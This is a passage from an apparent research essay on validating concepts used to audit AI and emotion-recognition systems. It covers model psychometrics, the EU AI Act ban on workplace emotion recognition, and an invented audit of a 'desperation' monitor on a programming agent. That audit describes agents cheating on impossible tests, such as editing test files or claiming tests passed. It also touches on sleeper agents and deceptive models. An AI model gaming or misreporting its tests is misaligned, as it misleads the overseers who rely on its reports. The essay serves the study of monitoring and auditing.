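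Writing the questions for models instead of people may not fix the problem. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five dimensions that replicated well, and the test was highly reliable, but it was apparently not valid for most of what it was supposed to measure. When 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves at only .09 on average, and at −.14 for *guardedness*, or how cautious a model is.

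Models may still have stable dispositions. The human raters and a panel of language models broadly agreed about which models were more guarded, with a correlation of .63. Persona vectors may capture such differences, because researchers can check them against behaviour without asking a model to describe itself. But on *responsiveness*, which covers how well a model adapts and engages, models' self-descriptions correlated with the panel's ratings at .53 and with people's ratings at only .18. Researchers who use a language model to choose the examples for a persona vector should therefore check some of those examples with human raters.

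Human personality structure does appear when models simulate people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models simulated individual people, and items such as "is talkative" and "is reserved" fell into the expected Big Five groups. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) supplied models with human trait scores and examined their answers to items not used in training. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the structure of these answers matched the human structure at .85, compared with .99 between two halves of the human sample. Supplying the trait scores builds in some of this resemblance.

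These results are compatible with the failures because a model can know that talkative people are usually not reserved without being either, much as Adolphs's patient S.M. could describe fear while showing few signs of it. A direction for extraversion may therefore represent the human concept well but still be a poor measure of the assistant's own character.

### Disputes about people and disputes about models

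A construct is *disputed at its source* when scientists disagree about it even in humans, whom it was designed to describe. It is *disputed in transfer* when they broadly accept it in humans but doubt that it applies to language models. The two can occur together.

| Construct | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Psychologists dispute whether categories such as anger are real kinds | It is unclear whether a system without a body can have emotional states |
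| Deception | It plainly occurs, though its exact definition is debated | It requires beliefs and intentions that models may lack |
| Belief | Everyday explanations depend on it, though philosophers debate what it is | It predicts capable models' answers in some tasks, but may last for only one conversation |
| Personality | The Big Five describe stable patterns in people's answers | The same questionnaires mostly measure other things |

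Researchers already disagree about all three questions for emotion in people, namely whether the category is a real kind, where it ends and what indicates it. For deception in people, the main difficulty is knowing what indicates it. Interrogators look for stress, for example, but a person can lie without feeling stressed. In models, it is also unclear whether deception exists at all, because a system with no beliefs can't deceive anyone in the strict sense.

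Validating a test in people does not settle whether it works on models. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle calls for an end to evaluating AI with human tests, describes it as an "ontological error" to treat results from such tests as evidence of human-like traits in models, because the tests were calibrated for a particular population. Meyer and colleagues' results support the warning about calibration. A neuroticism scale that works for thousands of people mostly measured the models' tendency to agree or disagree. But "ontological" may be too strong, since a test's failure doesn't show that the trait is absent.

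Disputes about whether a concept transfers from humans to models are often easier to make progress on, because the human case supplies a standard. People's beliefs guide many different decisions, so researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent in the same way. The results have differed between models. Researchers have no agreed standard for anger. To find out whether a model can be angry, they must first decide whether to look for a central state that controls behaviour, as Adolphs would, or for the categorisation of a body's sensations, as Barrett would, and they cannot settle that choice by experimenting on the model.

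Deception will probably become easier to label as models act as well as talk. Smith and colleagues note that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. A chatbot that only talks can't provide this evidence, but a programming agent can, for example by reporting that a test passed and then quietly avoiding the code that the test covers.

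## How should an auditor choose a set of concepts?

An auditor who has to report this month on a hiring program or a language-model monitor cannot wait for psychologists to agree about anger. She can still choose her concept vocabulary so that their disagreement does little damage to her conclusions. Social scientists have long put numbers on disputed concepts such as democracy and trust, and their work on measurement suggests a procedure:

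1. State the decision that the audit serves.
2. Write a definition, with observable indicators, before searching the network.
3. Choose the least disputed level of description that still serves the decision.
4. Measure how well coders agree at that level.
5. Test rival vocabularies, and baselines that use no concept at all.
6. Run a method without labels beside the labelled one.
7. Word the finding no more strongly than the evidence allows.

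### From a decision to a definition

Even the right way to measure height depends on the purpose. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that shoes do not usually count towards a person's height but can matter in ergonomics, and that sitting height may be more relevant than standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair. The right way to measure anger also depends on the purpose. A customer-service team that wants a senior colleague to answer angry emails only needs a unit that finds emails its staff would call angry. That kind of unit would not be enough for a clinic that wants to know how its patients feel.

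Once the purpose is clear, the auditor has to turn a word into something she can check. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguish four levels between an idea and a number. For the customer-service team, they might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "anger" |
| Systematised concept | The writer blames someone for a wrong and is hostile towards them |
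| Indicators | A coder's yes-or-no answers about blame and about hostility |
| Scores | 0, 1 or 2 for each email |

Adcock and Collier would check the scores only against the chosen definition and debate the definition's merits separately. Suppose a researcher gives Mexico before 2000 a democracy score of 5 out of 10. Better data could show whether the score fits the researcher's definition, but not whether the definition leaves out something essential to democracy.

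Jacobs and Wallach discuss *essentially contested* constructs, which have several and sometimes conflicting meanings. Their main example is fairness. They argue that many disputes about mathematical definitions of fairness are disputes about values, and that putting them in mathematical form makes them harder to follow for the people most affected. If two auditors disagree about whether "deception" includes leaving out awkward facts, a more accurate probe won't settle the disagreement. They have to say which meaning they are using and defend it.

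A convenient indicator can also replace the concept without anyone deciding that it should. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do, so even a perfect prediction of arrests could be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

The auditor should write her definition before searching because a large network has so many units to choose from. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes the same problem in economics, where AI has made measurement so easy that researchers must choose among many plausible measures of one concept. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated definitions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work by luck, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.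 She may still improve a definition after seeing some results, but she then needs to test the improved version on new examples.

Researchers often don't define the concepts they measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which papers from eight leading journals used a language model to measure a social concept. In 29, the researchers identified the concept only by a word or short phrase. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules about what to include and exclude.

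A language model may not follow detailed labeling rules, and Desai and colleagues cite a study in which such rules sometimes made models perform worse. An auditor who uses a language model to assign labels should therefore change a concept's definition and check that the labels change to match.

Li and colleagues recommend a protocol that begins with a definition of the concept and a list of things that a measure might pick up by mistake, such as topic, style or length. Researchers then collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. The borderline examples help show where the definition is unclear.

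### The least disputed description that will do

An auditor should consider concepts that describe movements or situations, such as lowered brows or having no permitted route left, before concepts that name mental states, such as anger or desperation. Inferring a mental state from a movement or situation may introduce an error, so she should leave that inference out if she can make her decision without it.

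The lowest-level concepts are not always the best choice. A list of pixel values would not help an employer decide anything, even though nobody disputes the brightness of a pixel. Lower-level descriptions can also be hard to apply. Even certified coders agree poorly about AU 20, the sideways stretch of the lips, and people can disagree about whether an agent may edit a test file that nobody told it to leave alone. The auditor can settle the test-file question by writing clearer rules for the task, but rules cannot settle whether a person is angry.

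Some decisions do depend on the disputed state. A therapist who wants to know whether a patient is sad needs more than a count of lowered lip corners. The auditor needs evidence that does not come from the face, such as what the patient reports, and the face score is no better supported than its relation to that evidence. If there is no such evidence, the auditor should tell the therapist that the program cannot support the decision.

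### Checking the labels and their rivals

The auditor can check whether people are able to apply her definition consistently by measuring coder agreement, corrected for chance, for both descriptions. If coders agree well that an agent has no permitted route left but poorly that it seems desperate, she has a practical reason to build the monitor on the first description. She should also report who the coders were and how many items they labelled. In six of the 50 tasks, Desai and colleagues found no figure for agreement between the human coders whose labels served as the standard.

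One paper checked its measurements of 68,000 posts against human labels for only 50. For a category that occurs in 1 per cent of posts, a random sample of 50 would contain no examples about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Auditors usually look for rare things, so they need to deliberately add cases where the unit is highly active and cases that a rival method flags but the unit does not.

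High agreement with labels is only one kind of evidence. Of the 42 tasks in which researchers attempted validation, 28 tested only one aspect of validity, and by far the most common check was a comparison with other measurements of the same concept. An "anger" unit could pass that check even if it responds to complaints rather than anger. The auditor should therefore test whether the unit's activity could also be explained by other concepts, or by simple measures that involve no mental concept, such as message length or the number of failed tests.

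Defining a concept differently can change an audit's conclusion as well as the concept's name. Porada found that tests of coreference, which define it in different ways, also rank language models differently. If one candidate monitor looks better under "desperation" and another under "no permitted route remains", the auditor has to work out which ranking matters for the decision at hand.

An auditor can often include a known influence in the analysis. In his study of benchmark scores, Kearns found that the main "capability" was a stand-in for model size. He then built a model that included size explicitly, which removed the misleading factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. An auditor could likewise include the number of failed attempts before asking what a "desperation" reading adds.

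Li and colleagues suggest another way to remove unwanted influences. They rewrite a text to take out the concept while keeping everything else as similar as possible, then subtract the second reading from the first:

estimate = *f*(original text) − *f*(rewritten text)

Suppose a session has a "desperation" reading of 8. The auditor rewrites the session with the same failures and the same tone, but adds a permitted way to finish. If the reading falls only to 6, three-quarters of it came from something other than the lack of a permitted way to finish. This inference holds only if the rewrite changed nothing else that matters, so someone has to compare the two versions.

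These tests all start from categories that somebody has already thought of, but a label-free method may reveal new ones. Dell and Rambachan describe a study in which Ludwig and Mullainathan used defendants' mug shots to predict whom judges would detain before trial. Known facial features and other recorded characteristics left much of the photographs' predictive power unexplained. A further procedure suggested two new descriptions, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", which held up on data not used to find them. An auditor who looked only for emotions in those faces would probably have missed both.

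However, removing the labels does not give the auditor natural categories. Li and colleagues show why mathematically. Suppose anger and length vary independently across messages, each following the same bell curve. We could describe the messages equally well with two mixed quantities, one that rises with both anger and length and another that rises with anger but falls with length. We cannot determine from the data alone which pair is right. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by assuming that only a few features are active at once, but its features depend partly on that assumption.

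### Matching the wording to the evidence

The final step is to write down what the tests support. For an "anger" unit, the wording might be as follows.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The unit predicts coders' labels on new messages | "It tracks what these coders call anger" |
| It still does so when swearing, complaints and topic point the other way | "It tracks their judgement of anger, and not only those cues" |
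| Steering with it changes behaviour more than matched controls do | "This direction influences the behaviour in tasks like these" |
| It matches evidence of people's anger that does not come from the coders | "It is a guide to anger in people like those tested" |

Success in one row does not imply success in another, since a direction can influence behaviour under the wrong name.

### A face-analysis program used in hiring

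Suppose a company is thinking of buying a program that scores job candidates for "enthusiasm" from recorded interviews. The company must decide whether recruiters may use the score to choose whom to invite back.

In the European Union, the law may settle this before anyone examines the network. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the legislators' reasons, which include "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. They mention limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. They also cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and the risk of discrimination.

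The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission's guidelines, which the same page describes as non-binding, extend the ban to recruitment and probation periods, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the same article of the Act, but the recitals explaining this change concern non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, not emotion recognition.

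The Act also distinguishes facial movements from emotions. Recital 18, in the text published by the Council of the EU, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes happiness, excitement and satisfaction, but not enthusiasm. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion.

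A seller might therefore be tempted to rename the "enthusiasm" score "smile intensity". The new name should make no difference if recruiters still treat a high score as a sign of enthusiasm. An auditor who follows the procedure above will also prefer to write about smiles, but she has to report both what the program responds to and what the employer uses it for, since describing the first does not change the second.

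Outside the EU, or for a regulator who wants to know how the program works, a technical audit is still useful. The auditor defines enthusiasm as the seller does, lists things that the program might respond to instead, and has certified coders record the candidates' facial movements. A second group rates how enthusiastic the candidates look. Suppose the program's score correlates .42 with the ratings and .70 with smiling, and that smiling correlates .60 with the ratings. To find out whether the score is related to rated enthusiasm among people who smile equally, she calculates a *partial correlation*:

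(.42 − .70 × .60) / √((1 − .70²)(1 − .60²)) = 0

In this invented case, smiling accounts for the whole relationship. But if the coders' record of smiling had a reliability of only .8, both of its correlations would shrink, and the same calculation would give about .13. An auditor who ignored the coders' errors might conclude that the program had found something in enthusiastic faces beyond a smile.

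She then adds a smile to an otherwise unchanged face, as Inagaki and colleagues did with their generated faces, and measures how much the score rises. She also compares the program with simple baselines, such as lighting and speaking time, and runs a label-free search for anything else that raises the score.

Even a program that measures smiles well may treat groups differently. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so the errors do not average out. Similarly, the score would consistently underrate candidates with facial paralysis, or those who learned to look serious in interviews.

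If the results come out this way, the auditor can claim that, in interviews like those tested, the score mainly follows how much a candidate smiles, and that adding a smile raises it. These results would not show that the program detects enthusiastic candidates or that enthusiastic people make better employees. Showing the latter would require evidence about how candidates perform after they are hired.

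### A monitor that raises an alert on "desperation"

Suppose a company's programming agent has a monitor that tracks the model's "desperate" vector. The decision is whether an alert should pause the agent until a person has looked at its work.

A less disputed description is that the agent cannot finish the task by any method its instructions allow. The auditor can design tasks for which this is true or false. Sofroniew and colleagues used seven programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. The auditor can pair each such problem with a nearly identical one that has an honest solution, and she will then know the right label for each without asking a coder to assign it.

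However, the agent might believe that it is stuck when a solution exists, or keep trying when none does. The auditor also needs cases where the agent's apparent view of its situation is wrong, and coders to judge that view from what the agent writes and tries. If the vector follows the agent's view rather than the facts, it may still be a useful warning.

Next she needs a baseline. A simple one is an alert that goes off after five failed tests in a row. Suppose she runs both alerts on 10,000 sessions, of which 200 contain cheating, and gets these invented results:

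| Alerts raised | Sessions | Sessions with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 80 |
| "Desperation" only | 200 | 40 |
| Failure counter only | 200 | 35 |
| Neither | 9,100 | 45 |

The two alerts look equally good on their own. Each goes off in 700 sessions, and they catch 120 and 115 cases of cheating. But among the sessions where the counter does not go off, the agent cheats in 20 per cent of those with a "desperation" alert and in about 0.5 per cent of those without. The vector therefore provides information that the counter doesn't, which gives the company a reason to keep both.

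This does not show that the extra information is desperation. The auditor should build a vector for "no permitted route remains" from stories or sessions that vary in emotional tone, then check whether the "desperate" vector still helps predict cheating after she controls for the new vector's reading. She should also look at the label-free features active in the same sessions, including the concealment features in Peiris's proposed test, because an agent could cheat without any unusual emotion reading.

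From these results, the auditor may claim that, in sessions like those tested, the agent cheated in 17 per cent of those with a "desperation" alert and 0.9 per cent of those without one. The results do not justify claiming that the agent was desperate. The absence of this alert also does not prove good behaviour, since 80 of the 200 cases of cheating occurred without it.

The EU's ban covers the emotions of natural persons, not of software, so it does not apply to this monitor. But emotion vectors also respond to what users feel. An employer who ran the monitor on recordings of staff talking to the agent and used the readings to judge their mood would come much closer to what the Act prohibits.

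### Reasons to keep a disputed concept

Sometimes a disputed word is the right one for an audit. If a manager turns down candidates who look angry to him, his judgement affects their careers whether or not they are angry. An audit of the manager's decisions, or of a program trained on them, has to include "looks angry to this manager" as a category. Replacing it with a list of facial movements would hide the reason for his decisions. The auditor only has to remember that the category describes how the manager sees people.

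An auditor may also choose a concept because it predicts behaviour. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, lists predictive validity among the parts of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Other parts include covering all relevant aspects of the construct and supporting known hypotheses about it. A "desperation" alert that predicts cheating therefore has some of the evidence it needs, even if "desperation" later proves to be a poor name.

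An auditor has less choice of concepts when she is checking compliance with a law. To check whether a company has complied with a ban on inferring emotions, she has to use the word "emotion". The ban applies to systems *intended* to detect emotions, so nobody has to show that emotions can be read from faces.

But a legal term may not mean what a scientist expects. Another part of the AI Act restricts crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* acknowledge that there is no generally agreed taxonomy of these traits. The examples they take from the Act include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car, so an auditor who looked for the Big Five personality traits would be testing for the wrong thing.

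Legislators can also doubt the science behind a concept and still permit its use. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, criticises the AI Act for banning emotion recognition only in narrowly defined cases despite the general doubts in recital 44. Legislators could answer that they limited the ban to places where people find it hard to refuse. That is a reasonable way to decide where the danger is greatest, but it doesn't make the readings more accurate elsewhere. An auditor should not treat a system as valid just because it is legal.

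In all these cases, the auditor can keep the disputed word and add a less disputed description. An alert might read "desperation vector high: five failed tests, no permitted route found". The person on duty then gets a familiar word and a description they can check.

### The costs of caution

Low-level vocabularies are long. One version of FACS has 33 action units, which allow 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, combinations of present and absent movements, even if some are physically impossible. Few of those combinations mean anything to a recruiter. Coding by hand is also slow. A certified coder can take up to two hours for each minute of video, so a 20-minute interview could take 40 hours. An auditor with only a week will have to choose short clips, or use software and check a sample by hand.

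The auditor therefore has to summarize, and each summary brings back some of the dispute. If she groups several movements under "tense face", she needs to define the group and test it like any other concept. The same applies to label-free features. A feature called "concealment" needs a definition as much as a probe for deception does. In Dell and Rambachan's account, finding a pattern is only the first stage, and researchers still have to define the concept and measure it.

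The strongest objection is that none of this matters for an alarm. A smoke detector is useful even to people who know nothing about combustion. Dell and Rambachan accept that how a measure works may not matter when the goal is prediction. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, and catching a case of cheating saves two hours of repairs, an alert that is right 17 per cent of the time saves about 20 minutes of repairs on average, or about ten minutes after subtracting the review. The alarm is then worth having, whatever it measures.

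This defence holds as long as conditions stay the same. The figure of 17 per cent comes from one model and one mix of tasks, and it may fall after the company updates the model or gives it different work. Someone who doesn't know what the vector tracks will find it harder to predict when that will happen. The auditor can partly address this by regularly checking a random sample of sessions, including silent ones.

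To choose a remedy, developers need to know why the agent cheats as well as when it is likely to. If desperation causes the cheating, a calmer model may help. If the agent cheats because it has no way to report that a task is impossible, developers would do better to give it one. The alarm would work equally well in both cases, so developers can't use its success to choose between these remedies.

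### Testing a vocabulary on models with known behaviours

Auditors seldom know the right answer about the model they are auditing, so it is hard to tell whether their vocabulary helped. AuditBench (2026) is a set of test models with behaviours that researchers trained into them, so the right answers are known. One team of auditors could work with emotion words, another with descriptions of situations and a third with unlabelled features, and the organisers could count how many of the behaviours each team found. The test should also include ordinary models, because a team with a rich vocabulary can find a plausible explanation for almost anything.

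A vocabulary that did well would have proved useful for finding behaviours of this kind, but its names could still be wrong. The researchers know what they trained a model to do, but not necessarily how the model does it. For example, a model trained to give false answers may do so from habit rather than to deceive. Trained-in behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, as they seem to have been in MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper agents.

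Researchers would learn more about names from such models if they trained them in contrasting pairs. They could train one agent to cheat only when no permitted route remains, and another to cheat whenever it can edit the test file, however easy the task. A monitor that detected cheating in general should raise alerts for both. If the "desperate" vector's activation predicted cheating in the first agent but stayed low while the second one cheated, the auditor would know that the activation depends on having no permitted route. She could then vary the emotional tone of the first agent's tasks to test whether desperation adds anything beyond that.
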